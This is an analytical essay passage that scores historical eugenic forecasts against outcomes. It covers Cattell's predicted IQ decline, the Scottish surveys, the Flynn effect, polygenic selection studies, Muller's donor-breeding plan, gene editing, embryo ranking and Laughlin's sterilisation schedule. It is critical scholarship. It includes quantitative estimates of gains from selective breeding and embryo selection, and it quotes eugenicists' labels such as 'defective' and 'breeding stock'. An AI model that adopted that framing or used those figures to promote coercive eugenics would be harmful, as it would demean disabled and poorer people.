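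A fall of 1.5 points in average IQ would have a large effect on the number of people at either extreme. Fraser Roberts calculated that a single generation would bring 20% fewer people with an IQ of 130 or more, and over 20% more with an IQ of 70 or less. The arithmetic is sound, since on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, lowering the average from 100 to 98.5 cuts the share above 130 from about 2.3% to 1.8% and raises the share below 70 from 2.3% to 2.9%.

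Fraser Roberts was more careful than Cattell about projecting the trend. He thought it "inconceivable" that intelligence had been falling at this rate for very long. Projected backwards, Cattell's rate of one point a decade would give the average person in 1637 an IQ of 130. Fraser Roberts dated the difference in family size to the late nineteenth century, when birth rates fell first and furthest among the most intelligent. Because the difference had appeared suddenly, it might also disappear suddenly, and he saw some evidence that the decline was already slowing. Even so, he called the likely effect "catastrophic" if it continued for a considerable period.

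### Fisher on the decline of civilisations

Cattell thought England might decline as ancient Greece had. He wrote that Greek ideas lost their home when the germ plasm of Homer and Plato died out. Ronald Fisher had already developed a similar theory in the last chapters of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), six years after he calculated how fast selection could reduce feeble-mindedness.

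Fisher wanted to explain why successful people had few children. As Fraser Roberts summarised the argument, a small family is an economic advantage in every walk of life because the parents can spend more on each child. A boy with one brother is more likely to stay at school and rise into a better-paid class than an equally able boy with seven siblings. People therefore rise partly because they are able and partly because they come from small families. If ability and low fertility are both inherited, the genes for both accumulate in the same people in the upper classes. Those people have few children, so the genes for ability gradually die out. Fisher believed that this process had brought down earlier civilisations and threatened his own.

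Fisher's theory is harder to score than Cattell's forecast. He gave no date for Britain's decline, so the theory has no timing ratio, and no test scores exist for the Romans. Fraser Roberts presented it as one possible cause among several, alongside prudence, late marriage and a wider range of interests, and called all discussion of causes speculative. But the theory implied that intelligence should be falling in the 1930s, and a survey could test that.

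### The Scottish surveys of 1932 and 1947

On 1 June 1932, Scotland gave an intelligence test to 87,498 children born in 1921, about 95% of those at school. Godfrey Thomson, professor of education at Edinburgh, wrote the test, and the survey's purpose was educational. According to Deary's *An intelligent Scotland* (2013), Fraser Roberts suggested repeating the survey to look for a decline. Alexander Carr-Saunders, who chaired Britain's Population Investigation Committee, passed the suggestion to Thomson in 1945, and the Eugenics Society helped pay for the work. In 1930, Thomson had called differential fertility "the most important social problem we have with us today". The people behind the second survey therefore had reason to expect a fall.

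On 4 June 1947, almost every child in Scotland who was born in 1936 took the same test. Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947* gives the results for 70,805 of them. The average score rose from 34.5 out of 76 in 1932 to 36.7 in 1947.

The standard deviation in 1932 was about 15.5 points, so the rise of 2.2 points was 0.14 of a standard deviation, or about 2.1 IQ points. Cattell's rate implied a fall of 1.5 points over the same 15 years, or 0.75 to 1 point on the Binet scale. With so many children, chance variation in either average was less than a tenth of a point.

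Girls improved by 3.2 points and boys by only 1.4. Something other than differential fertility must have favoured the girls. Differential fertility changes which families the children come from, and those families have both sons and daughters, so it should affect the two sexes about equally.

*Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age* records that 1,208 children also took the Terman–Merrill, an individual IQ test. But the children tested individually in 1932 had taken an earlier version of it, so the group test is the better comparison.

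### Cattell's repeat and the English results

W. G. Emmett, a colleague of Thomson's, looked for the decline in ten English districts and reported in 1950 that the average score had barely changed. Cattell arranged for a new set of Leicester ten-year-olds to take his tests in 1949, 13 years after the original survey. He had predicted a fall of about 1.3 points, but the average rose by about the same amount.

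Cattell's warning cannot have prevented the decline by persuading people to act, because the Scottish children tested in 1947 were born the year before his book appeared. Britain introduced flat-rate family allowances in 1946. The Spectator article had condemned Continental allowances for encouraging unskilled workers, but not professional families, to have children.

The surveys supported part of Cattell's argument. Scottish children from large families still had lower scores on average in 1947, as his first premise implied, but the overall average had risen.

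### Hidden decline or no decline

Cattell thought that inborn ability might still be falling and that better conditions and greater familiarity with tests had hidden the change. According to Deary, Thomson also worried that the public now knew more about what was in mental tests, and he never accepted that the survey had ruled out a decline. In 1949 he and Carlos Blacker of the Eugenics Society were still discussing a "Galton Subsidy" for bright children from poor families.

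The suspicion that familiarity with tests had raised scores was reasonable, since Thomson's small research group distributed more than a million tests in one year. But the children's genes and schooling were both changing, and a single average score could not separate the two effects. By appealing to a hidden decline, Cattell and Thomson also made their theory much harder to test. Cattell had forecast that measured intelligence would fall, affecting schools, crime and employment, but a fall that nobody could detect in test scores would not have those effects.

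Lionel Penrose doubted that there was a genetic decline. He had pointed out in *Is our national intelligence declining?* that a falling birth rate affects children in ways unconnected with their parents' ability. For instance, a larger share of them are first-born, and first-born children are more exposed to injury at birth. In the late 1940s he showed that a population's intelligence could remain stable even if moderately dull people had the largest families. The most severely disabled people have hardly any children, and their low fertility could balance the high fertility of the group just above them. His model showed that Cattell could not infer a decline from family size alone, though it did not prove that such a balance existed.

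Large families may also lower children's scores directly, because parents have less time and money for each child. If so, upbringing would explain some of the pattern that Cattell found, and smaller families would tend to raise scores. Fraser Roberts firmly rejected this idea. When newspapers reported one of his lectures in 1938, the novelist J. B. Priestley defended large families, and Fraser Roberts realised that his own wording had helped to suggest that small families make children bright. Researchers still disagree about how large the direct effect of family size is.

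### The long rise in test scores

The increase in Scotland was an early sign of a much larger one. When publishers revise an IQ test, they set the average score of the new sample to 100. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, looked for studies in which the same people had taken both an old and a new test. In one comparison, people who scored 100 against a sample from 1972 scored 108 against a sample from 1947, so Americans had apparently gained 8 points in 25 years.

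Flynn eventually found 73 such studies, covering 7,500 people between the ages of 2 and 48. White Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, rising steadily by about three points a decade. At the rate Cattell forecast, they would have lost 4.6 points. Psychologists now call the rise the Flynn effect, and they have found it in many other countries.

The causes of the rise in test scores are still disputed. Children spent longer at school, ate better, had fewer serious infections and grew up in smaller families. More adults did office work, which UnHerd lists among the changes that may have made people better at abstract reasoning. People also became used to tests. In some countries the gains were largest among those with low scores. Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* describes a comparison of Spanish children 30 years apart in which the average rose by 9.7 points, with almost no change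 in the top half. This suggests that improvements for the worst-off children mattered there, though other countries saw gains at every level.

The rise in scores does not mean that people in 1932 were as incapable as their scores on a modern test would suggest. In 1987 Flynn argued that the tests must measure only a minor kind of abstract problem-solving. His argument does little to support Cattell's forecast, because if the tests do not measure intelligence well, the scores of the Leicester children were poor evidence of a national decline.

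Genetic change cannot explain gains of this size over two generations. Height is among the most heritable human traits, yet British men born in 1996 are nearly 10 cm taller than those born in 1896. Cattell's second premise therefore did not justify ignoring the environment.

### The recent reversal

Intelligence test scores have stopped rising in several countries and fallen in some. Prospect reports that British teenagers scored two points lower in 2008 than in 1980 on the same test, and that those in the top half scored up to six points lower. The psychologist Timothy Bates writes in The Spectator that Flynn found Nordic scores had been falling since the mid-1990s and projected a total loss of seven points by 2025. UnHerd (2023) reports declines in the United States, France, Finland and the German-speaking countries, and mentions lower motivation among test-takers as one possible explanation.

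Cattell thought intelligence was already declining in 1937, but scores then rose for about half a century, so their later fall does not vindicate his forecast. Norwegian data also count against a genetic explanation. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers who had taken the army's tests in different years, and reported in 2018 that both the rise and the fall appeared within families. Differential fertility changes how many children each family has, which would not make a younger brother score lower than an older one.

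### What genetic studies have found

Researchers can now look for the hidden decline directly with a *polygenic score*, a number that sums many small genetic effects to predict a trait. The largest early study came from Iceland, where almost complete family records go back more than a century. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Kong, Frigge and colleagues calculated a score for years of schooling. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer.

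These differences imply a very slow decline. The women averaged 2.84 children, and a mother supplies half of a child's genes, so the women's contribution to the change per generation is (−0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84, or about −0.015 units. Dividing by the mothers' average age at childbirth, 27.5 years, gives about −0.005 units a decade. The men's contribution brings the total to almost −0.009. People with high scores also have their children later, which slows their contribution to later generations and changes the total to about −0.010.

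Comparing the average scores of Icelanders born in different years gave a similar result. Among those born from 1940 onwards, the average score fell by 0.012 units a decade. The fall looked steeper among people born earlier, but people with higher scores live longer, so the oldest people sampled were not typical of their generation.

The score accounted for only 3.74% of the variation in schooling. If all genetic differences together account for 30%, and the unmeasured part has a similar relation to family size, the full genetic component should be falling about 2.8 times as fast as the score (√(30 ÷ 3.74)). Kong and colleagues tested this rule on a weaker version of the score. Under the rule, the stronger version should fall 1.22 times as fast as the weaker one, and it did.

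Among 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an IQ test, each additional unit of the score went with 3.8 more IQ points, so the measured decline in the score corresponds to a loss of 0.038 points a decade. For the whole genetic component, Kong and colleagues extrapolated a loss of 0.30 points a decade, about eight times as much, because a complete score would fall 2.8 times as fast and predict IQ 2.8 times as well. Even this larger loss is only a tenth of the gain of three points a decade that Flynn had found in the United States.

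British data point in the same direction. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022), Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people in UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. People whose scores predicted more schooling and higher earnings had fewer children, and the number of siblings they reported suggested the same was true of their parents' generation. The volunteers were not typical of the population, and correcting for this made the effects 48% larger on average, but still small. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui thought it too early to tell whether the changes would matter for population averages.

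The pattern was strongest among people with low incomes and little education. An economic theory may explain why. Higher earnings make children easier to afford, but they also mean parents lose more income when they take time off work, and for poorer people that loss may matter more. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui note that Fisher predicted some of their results in 1930.

Parents' age also matters. In Iceland, the link between the education score and family size disappeared when Kong and colleagues excluded children born to women aged 21 or younger and men aged 22 or younger. This kind of selection depends on how many people become parents very young, which can change within a generation, so Fraser Roberts had good reason to doubt that the trend would last for centuries.

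Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) tried to estimate the effect on IQ itself in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*. Using 8,827 white participants in a national survey, they calculated a genetic decline in cognitive performance of 0.055 standard deviations a generation, which implies a fall of 0.59 IQ points if about half the variation is genetic. They said the figure could "only be considered a guess" because it relies on a noisy score and assumes that genes have the same effects over time.

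### Schooling is not intelligence

A genetic score for schooling predicts how long people stay in education, which depends on more than ability. In Iceland, people who scored one unit higher had IQs a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average, so the score accounted for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score also reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards, which could affect when people have children regardless of their intelligence.

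The score reflects more than the direct effects of a person's own genes. Parents who carry genes linked to schooling also tend to provide homes with more books and money, and educated people tend to marry each other. *Genetic effects on migration behavior contribute to increasing spatial differentiation* shows that in Estonia, people in the counties around Tallinn and Tartu, the two largest cities, have higher education scores than people elsewhere, and that the differences between counties have grown as people have moved. A researcher who sampled only villages could mistake migration for a national decline. Cattell recognised this problem in 1937, when he attributed the low scores in Devon to brighter families leaving for the towns. The genetic data also come overwhelmingly from people of European ancestry and over-represent those of higher status (Abdellaoui, 2025).

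School records also do not show which genes are becoming more common. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) used the population register to count the children of Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education averaged 2.14 children and women with higher education 1.74. Among men, the averages were 1.64 and 1.98. With the sexes weighted equally, the least and most educated groups had almost the same number, 1.89 and 1.86. The register misses some fathers, probably mostly men with little education, so the true difference among men is probably smaller. In Iceland, men with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children, although men with more schooling did not.

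### How wrong Cattell was

The table puts the estimates on a common footing, using 30 years as a generation for Iceland and for the changes in test scores.

| What changed | Population | IQ points per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cattell's forecast, on his own scale | Leicester and South Devon, 1937 | −3 |
| Cattell's forecast, on the Binet scale | Leicester and South Devon, 1937 | −1.5 to −2 |
| Fraser Roberts's forecast | Bath, 1940 | Just over −1.5 |
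| Genetic score for schooling, as measured by Kong and colleagues | Iceland, births from 1910 to 1990 | −0.1 |
| Whole genetic component, extrapolated | Iceland, births from 1910 to 1990 | −0.9 |
| Genetic effect estimated by Hugh-Jones and Edwards | White Americans | −0.6 |
| Actual test scores | Scotland, 1932 to 1947 | About +4 |
| Actual test scores | White Americans, 1932 to 1978 | About +9 |

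Cattell was probably right that differential fertility was lowering the genetic component of intelligence. On the Binet scale, his estimate was about two to three times the larger modern estimates. Fertility may have differed more by ability in the 1930s than it did later, so he could have exaggerated less than this comparison suggests. He could also have exaggerated much more, because the modern figures are extrapolated from weak scores.

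His forecast of test scores was wrong even about the direction. For Scotland, he missed by 3.6 points, while someone who expected no change would have missed by 2.1. The change in average scores is the sum of two parts:

change in average score = effect of selection + effect of changing conditions

Cattell estimated the effect of selection but in practice assumed that changing conditions would have no effect. He would still have predicted a fall if he had cut his estimate of selection to a third. He needed a separate forecast of schooling, health and family size, all of which were already changing in 1937.

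The social predictions in The Spectator failed for the same reason. Britain had close to full employment for about 25 years after the war, and industry employed many more skilled workers. Recorded juvenile crime did increase from the mid-1950s, as the article had predicted, but the mechanism it proposed, falling test scores, cannot have been the cause because scores were rising.

The article began with another trend that had seemed certain to continue, Britain's low birth rate. Several leading demographers agreed that within a generation the island's population would be smaller and older. They were right about the ageing, but people started having larger families in the 1940s, and the population of Great Britain grew from about 46 million in 1937 to more than 53 million in 1967.

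## Judging forecasts of selective breeding and genetic alteration

Two years before Cattell forecast what would happen to intelligence if nobody intervened, Hermann Muller's *Out of the Night* (1935) forecast how much a society could gain by intervening. Muller proposed that some women, otherwise living ordinary married lives, should conceive some or all of their children by artificial insemination with the sperm of outstanding men. Within "a paltry century or two", he wrote, most people could have the "innate quality" of Lenin, Newton, Beethoven or Marx, or even combine their abilities. *Revolution in Ourselves* (1936), a review in The Spectator, expressed very little doubt that this was possible and said two or three generations would be enough for a radical change.

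This is a conditional forecast, like Galton's promise of a gifted race. No country adopted the plan, so a scorer can judge only whether it was feasible. Artificial insemination was no obstacle, since animal breeders already used it routinely and doctors had occasionally used it in women.

### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders predict the result of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

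response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents average above the population they come from. The response is how far their children average above that population. Galton's estimate that children keep two-thirds of their parents' height advantage corresponds to a heritability of two-thirds.

Muller's plan can be checked by putting it in terms of IQ, though he did not do so himself. Suppose the donors average 60 IQ points above the population, the mothers are a random sample of women, and heritability is 0.5. Fathers and mothers contribute equally, so the selection differential is (60 + 0) ÷ 2 = 30 points. If donors father every child, the population average rises by 0.5 × 30 = 15 points a generation. If they father only a tenth of children, it rises by 1.5 points.

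On a bell curve, about 1 man in 30,000 is 60 points above average. If the donors in each generation are 60 points above that generation's average, the gains add up. The table is based on an assumed generation length of 30 years.

| Share of births using donors | Gain per generation | Generations to gain 60 points | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 points | 4 | 120 |
| Half | 7.5 points | 8 | 240 |
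| A tenth | 1.5 points | 40 | 1,200 |
| A hundredth | 0.15 points | 400 | 12,000 |

Once the average had risen by 60 points, half the population would match or exceed the original donors, which is close to what Muller promised. Reaching that level in 200 years would require donors for about 60% of all births. Even if heritability were only 0.3, the population would gain 9 points a generation and reach that level in 200 years if donors were used for every birth.

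The result is different if a society keeps using stored sperm from the first group of donors. Only the genetic part of the donors' lead can be inherited, which is 30 of the 60 points when heritability is 0.5. Each generation closes half of the remaining gap, so the average is 15 points above where it started, then 22.5, then 26.25, and never passes 30. After four generations the average IQ would be about 130 rather than 160. Muller could fairly reply that he had promised only the donors' innate quality, and that the population would be within two points of it.

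### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows the right heritability to use. According to Faherty's *The quest to breed gifted children*, scientists accept that genes account for at least half of the differences in intelligence. But some of that half may come from particular combinations of genes, which are lost because a child receives only half of the father's genes. Provine (1986) notes that many easily measured differences between individuals are inherited weakly or not at all. Heritability estimates from ordinary families also may not hold for men 60 points above average.

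Long experiments with plants give Muller some support. In 1896 researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for kernel oil, which rose from about 5% to about 20% over 100 generations, far beyond anything in the original crop. Selection on many small genetic differences can therefore move a population well outside its starting range. *Defending eugenics* (2018), a philosophical defence of selection, cites Galton's comparison between people and domesticated animals. The comparison is good evidence that large changes are possible, but breeders choose both parents, keep feed and housing fairly constant, and discard the failures, none of which was part of Muller's plan.

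Living conditions would also have changed during his two centuries. Test scores rose for decades without any selective breeding, so higher scores would not have proved that the plan was working. The geneticist James Crow wrote in 1966 that human evolution is hard to predict because "man himself plays such a decisive role" (quoted in Collins's *James Crow on the quality of people*).

The effect of inbreeding is easier to calculate. In the extreme case, one man fathers a whole generation, so its members are all half-siblings. Suppose he carries one copy of a harmful recessive variant that none of the mothers has. Half of his children are carriers. When those children have children together, both partners are carriers in a quarter of couples, and a quarter of those couples' children have the disorder, so 1 grandchild in 16 is affected. By Penrose's estimate, about two donors in three would carry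 at least one such variant.

Selective breeding for a desired trait can also spread a harmful gene, as it did in dairy cattle. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, an American bull born in 1962, had excellent genes for milk production and millions of descendants. He also carried a lethal recessive variant. Geneticists later estimated that it had caused about half a million miscarriages in cows.

Using many donors removes most of the danger. If 1,000 men contributed equally, only about 1 couple in 1,000 in the next generation would share a father. But of Britain's roughly 22 million males in 1935, including small boys and old men, only about 700 would have been 60 points above average. Each would have had to father about 1,000 children a year to account for every birth. A larger pool would have meant less exceptional donors, and so a smaller gain.

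Selecting for one trait can also change others, because many genes affect more than one trait. Cows selected for milk became less fertile for decades, until breeders began selecting for fertility as well. In Iceland, genetic variants associated with longer schooling are also associated with having slightly fewer children, so a programme that selected for ability might have had a similar problem.

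Muller wanted to select for what he called "comradeliness" as well as intelligence, and selecting for a second trait slows progress on the first. If the two traits are unrelated and count equally, donors chosen just as strictly on their combined score would average about 42 points above the mean in intelligence (60 ÷ √2) instead of 60. The gain in intelligence would fall from 15 points a generation to less than 11.

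### Recognising a good donor

A man's achievements are an uncertain guide to what his children will inherit. If heritability is 0.5, donors who all score 60 IQ points above average would have a mean genetic lead of 30 points. Their individual leads would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so about 95% would fall between 15 and 45. Newton and Beethoven never took an intelligence test, and fame depends on opportunity as well as talent. Even Muller changed his choices, and no longer included Lenin and Marx among his examples when he revived the plan in the late 1950s.

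Cattle breeders solve this problem by judging a bull on his daughters' milk. The equivalent test for a human donor would take about 20 years, because his first children would have to grow up. Muller later proposed freezing sperm and using it well after the donor's death, when people could judge his whole life. This would have made progress much slower. If donors died at 70 and clinics waited another 20 years, fathers would in effect be 90 when their children were born. With mothers aged 30, the average gap between parents and children would rise from 30 years to 60, and the 60-point gain would take 240 years instead of 120.

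The California businessman Robert Graham opened a sperm bank in 1976 that at first carried Muller's name. It could have provided a small test of the forecast, but only three Nobel laureates contributed and, as Faherty reports, none of them fathered a child through the bank. Graham meant to study the 200 or so children from other donors but never did. The results would have been hard to interpret, because parents who seek out such a donor probably do a great deal else for their children.

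Muller deserves partial credit for feasibility. Selective breeding could probably have raised average inborn ability by a large amount within two centuries if it had covered most births. He had much less reason to expect a population of Newtons and Beethovens. A population with higher test scores would not necessarily have those men's particular gifts, and no breeding experiment had shown that anyone could combine them.

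### Radium, X-rays and mutation at will

Selection can only rearrange the variants that people already have. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries hoped to create new ones. He had seen new forms appear suddenly among his evening primroses, and he believed that such jumps, which he called mutations, produced new species. He expected that botanists who understood the laws of mutation would eventually produce mutations at will. In 1904, at the opening of a research station at Cold Spring Harbor, he suggested trying X-rays and radium.

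Others were already excited about radium, which physicists had found to release energy for years without visible change. Some writers thought it might hold the secret of life. The American botanist Daniel MacDougal injected the ovaries of evening primroses and other plants with various solutions and announced that he had produced new types, but other botanists could not repeat his results.

De Vries was right that radiation could cause mutations, and Muller proved it 23 years after the Cold Spring Harbor speech. De Vries gave no date beyond "sooner or later", so the forecast has no timing ratio. He was mostly wrong about the mechanism. His primroses had an unusual arrangement of chromosomes, and many of his new forms came from extra or rearranged chromosomes rather than changes in single genes.

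He was also wrong to expect radiation to produce mutations "at will". Muller's heaviest X-ray doses raised the mutation rate in flies about 150-fold, but the changes were random and most of those with a visible effect were harmful. Plant breeders could still use such mutations because they can expose thousands of seeds, grow them all and keep the few good plants, which nobody could do with children. Breeders have released more than 3,000 crop varieties with such mutations in their ancestry.

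Muller expected much finer control eventually. In a passage of *Out of the Night* that Stafforini reprints, he divided the history of life into three phases. In the first, nature shaped living things. In the second, people reshaped their surroundings. In the third, which would be long, life would "shape itself into an increasingly sublime creation". He gave no date or method for this, so a scorer can credit him with very little beyond the general direction.

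### Changing a chosen gene

Gene editing provided the missing control. The most widely used system, CRISPR, dates from 2012. A researcher supplies a guide molecule that matches a stretch of about 20 DNA letters and leads a cutting protein to it. Each position can hold any of four letters, so there are about a trillion (4²⁰) possible sequences of this length. The human genome has only about three billion letters, so a well-chosen sequence usually occurs just once, although the protein sometimes cuts at places that nearly match. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell then repairs the break. A newer method, *base editing*, cuts only one strand and changes a single letter.

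Doctors can use these tools to edit cells in a patient's body, such as blood stem cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. They can also edit an egg, sperm or embryo, and later generations may then inherit the change (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026). Only the second use resembles what the early forecasters wanted, but the first has progressed much faster.

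In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a base editor that researchers had designed for his mutation. His liver could not clear ammonia from the blood, a condition that kills about half of affected babies early in life. The team made the treatment in about six months. The Irish Times's *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes such a baby as cured, which slightly overstates the result. The doctors reported that he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, but not that he needed no further care. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients treated in this way can still pass the original mutation to their children.

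In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first known gene-edited children, twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A court later revealed a third child, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, and He spent three years in prison. His experiment showed that people could be born from edited embryos but not that the editing had benefited them. The twins did not have the natural variant known to protect against HIV, and there were signs that the edits differed between cells. Nobody has reported health problems in the girls, but this is weak evidence of safety because little information about them is public.

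### Embryo editing in late 2026

The best recent evidence comes from a study of base editing in human embryos, which Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University published in September 2026. The team edited fertilised eggs and followed them for six or seven days, and it never intended to start a pregnancy. It chose one gene that affects cholesterol and two that affect haemoglobin, mainly because researchers already understood these genes well.

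The team also compared base editing with CRISPR. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) reports that early embryos repaired damage to one strand of DNA well but often failed to repair breaks in both strands. This helps explain why CRISPR had earlier caused some embryos to lose whole chromosomes or large parts of them.

In some experiments, every cell of the embryo had the intended change, and the embryo seemed to develop normally. But base editing also caused some large deletions, though far fewer than CRISPR, and altered other parts of the genome. Scientific American had reported in June, based on an early version of the paper, that the edited embryos had no large deletions, so the published result is less encouraging.

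Many embryos were also mosaics, with different changes in different cells. This is a serious problem for a clinic because testing a few cells cannot show what the rest contain. Embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA at high levels, but tolerated it as a protein. Egli concluded that nobody can yet use the method safely to make a baby, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). His colleague Stepan Jerabek thinks some of the risk is unavoidable because every edit begins by damaging DNA.

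Several companies want to go further. Undark (2026) names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March after its founders fell out. One of the founders, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes the new company's aim as proving that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. The Columbia results suggest proving this will be difficult.

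Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease do not need gene editing. If both partners carry the same recessive variant, each embryo has a three in four chance of being unaffected. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. A clinic can usually test the embryos and transfer a healthy one, a method used for some disorders since 1990. Editing would mainly help the few couples who can't produce an unaffected embryo, such as those in which both partners have the same recessive disorder.

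Editing many genes at once would be closer to what Muller imagined. In January 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that changing fairly few variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and several other conditions. Critics replied in the same journal that the method was unsafe and the predicted benefits unproven. Researchers often know only that a variant is common in people with a disease, and the cause may be another variant nearby.

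Safety also becomes harder to achieve with each additional edit. If an edit has a 95% chance of working without damage, ten edits have about a 60% chance of all succeeding (0.95¹⁰). Intelligence would need many more edits. If each added 0.2 IQ points, a 15-point gain would take 75, and the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 2%.

### Selecting embryos by polygenic score

A clinic can also calculate a polygenic score for each of a couple's embryos and transfer the one with the highest score. This is selection, as in Muller's plan, but the couple remain the genetic parents. The average gain over choosing at random depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score predicts the trait. For IQ, it is

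gain = k × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts in the general population. It is divided by two because the scores of full siblings have only half the variance of those of unrelated people. The factor k measures how far the best of several embryos is likely to be above the average one. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

| Variation in IQ predicted by the score | Gain from the best of 5 | Gain from the best of 10 |
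|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 50% (a perfect score, if heritability is 0.5) | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Ehud Karavani and colleagues similarly calculated in 2019 that the scores then available would give a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. They also found that, in large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. In 2024 the American company Heliospect Genomics told undercover reporters that its method could add more than six IQ points. Under the formula, a gain that large is possible only with a strong score or a very large number of embryos. By 2025 companies including Nucleus Genomics were publicly offering to rank embryos by predicted IQ.

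The figures in the table are probably too high for most couples. Part of a score's predictive power reflects upbringing, which all of a couple's embryos would share. If upbringing accounts for half of the prediction, the gain is half as large. Many couples have fewer than five usable embryos, and the best one may not lead to a birth. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry.

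A gain of four IQ points would be hard for parents to notice. Siblings differ by about 12 points on average, so a child chosen from five embryos would have only about a 60% chance of outscoring a sibling from an embryo picked at random. For disease, companies can make small benefits look large by quoting relative risk. If selection halves a 1% risk, 200 couples must use it to prevent one case.

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that clinics should not yet offer such screening. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, describes one company, Nucleus, as already mired in controversy over its claims. The critics are right that a couple cannot expect a dramatic result, but the expected gain is probably above zero, and better scores will increase it.

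### Goals reached by another route

Several of the forecasters' aims became feasible by methods that they did not foresee or did not think important.

| Goal | Route forecast | Route that worked | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people disabled by recessive disorders | Stopping affected people from having children | Testing embryos, and treating newborns | Routine for some disorders |
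| Changing genes at will | Radium or X-rays | Gene editing | In use on patients' body cells, but unsafe in embryos |
| Children selected for ability | Sperm from outstanding men | Ranking a couple's own embryos | A gain of a few IQ points at most for typical couples |
| Higher intelligence test scores | Selective breeding | Probably schooling, health and other living conditions | Large gains in the twentieth century, since reversed in some countries |

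Scoring these forecasts only on whether their goals were achievable is generous, because most of them predicted methods that did not work. The choice of standard matters most for recessive disorders. Eugenicists were right that medicine would one day prevent much of the disability these disorders cause, but they used that prospect to justify sterilising people, and the methods that succeeded did not require sterilisation.

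White Americans gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, close to what Muller's plan would have produced in one generation if it had covered every birth. The gain does not fulfil his forecast, because it came from better conditions rather than the better heredity he promised. But anyone in 1935 who mainly wanted children to do better on tests would have been wiser to invest in schools and health than in sperm banks.

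## Comparing predicted with actual public acceptance

Muller wanted women to volunteer for his plan, whereas two decades earlier Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office had proposed to improve American heredity by compulsion. Laughlin presented his figures in January 1914 at a respectable conference in Battle Creek, Michigan. The Race Betterment Foundation's *Proceedings of the First National Conference on Race Betterment* (1914) list talks on dentistry, tobacco and badly behaved boys, and the mayor gave prizes to babies. In *Calculations on the Working Out of a Proposed Program of Sterilization*, Laughlin (1914) calculated that stopping the "lowest" tenth of Americans from having children would take fifteen million sterilisations over about 65 years.

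### Fifteen million operations

The University of Virginia's *Leaders of the Eugenics Movement in Virginia* quotes the schedule, which began with 92,400 operations in 1915 and rose to 415,000 a year by 1980. Laughlin set out his assumptions on a lantern slide, which survives in the Eugenics Archive's *Working out of the segregation and sterilization program* (1915):

- The "breeding stock" of defectives, including relatives who showed no defect, made up 10% of the population.
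- Those still free to have children would multiply slightly faster than everyone else, by an extra 5% every five years.
- Prisons, asylums and similar institutions, which held 0.914% of Americans in 1910, would also grow by an extra 5% every five years.
- The inmates would match the whole tenth in age and sex.
- The average stay would be five years, and surgeons would sterilise everyone who could still have children before release.
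- The federal government would turn away immigrants whose inborn traits would place them in the lowest tenth.

The 10% figure had little evidence behind it. Laughlin had been secretary of a committee that reported to a eugenics congress in London in 1912. Van Wagenen's *Preliminary Report of the Committee of the Eugenic Section* gives 634,877 people in custody, or 0.8% of the population. The committee thought it "doubtless, conservative" to add three million people outside institutions whom it considered equally defective. It then added seven million borderline cases who it believed could barely look after themselves and had too many defective relatives to be useful parents. Only the people in custody, 6% of the 10.6 million total, had been counted.

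Laughlin's assumption about institutions also proved wrong, though he could hardly have known that it would. He assumed that the share of the population in institutions would grow by 5% every five years, which would nearly double it by 1980 (1.05¹³ = 1.89). Instead, the number of patients in American state mental hospitals fell from about 560,000 in 1955 to fewer than 140,000 in 1980.

Laughlin made his forecast conditional on the states applying the programme consistently, so their failure to do so does not make it wrong. But the plan needed much more acceptance than it got. Wellerstein (2011), in *States of Eugenics*, reports 63,643 sterilisations under the state programmes between 1907 and 1964. That is 0.4% of fifteen million, and less than Laughlin's quota for 1915 alone.

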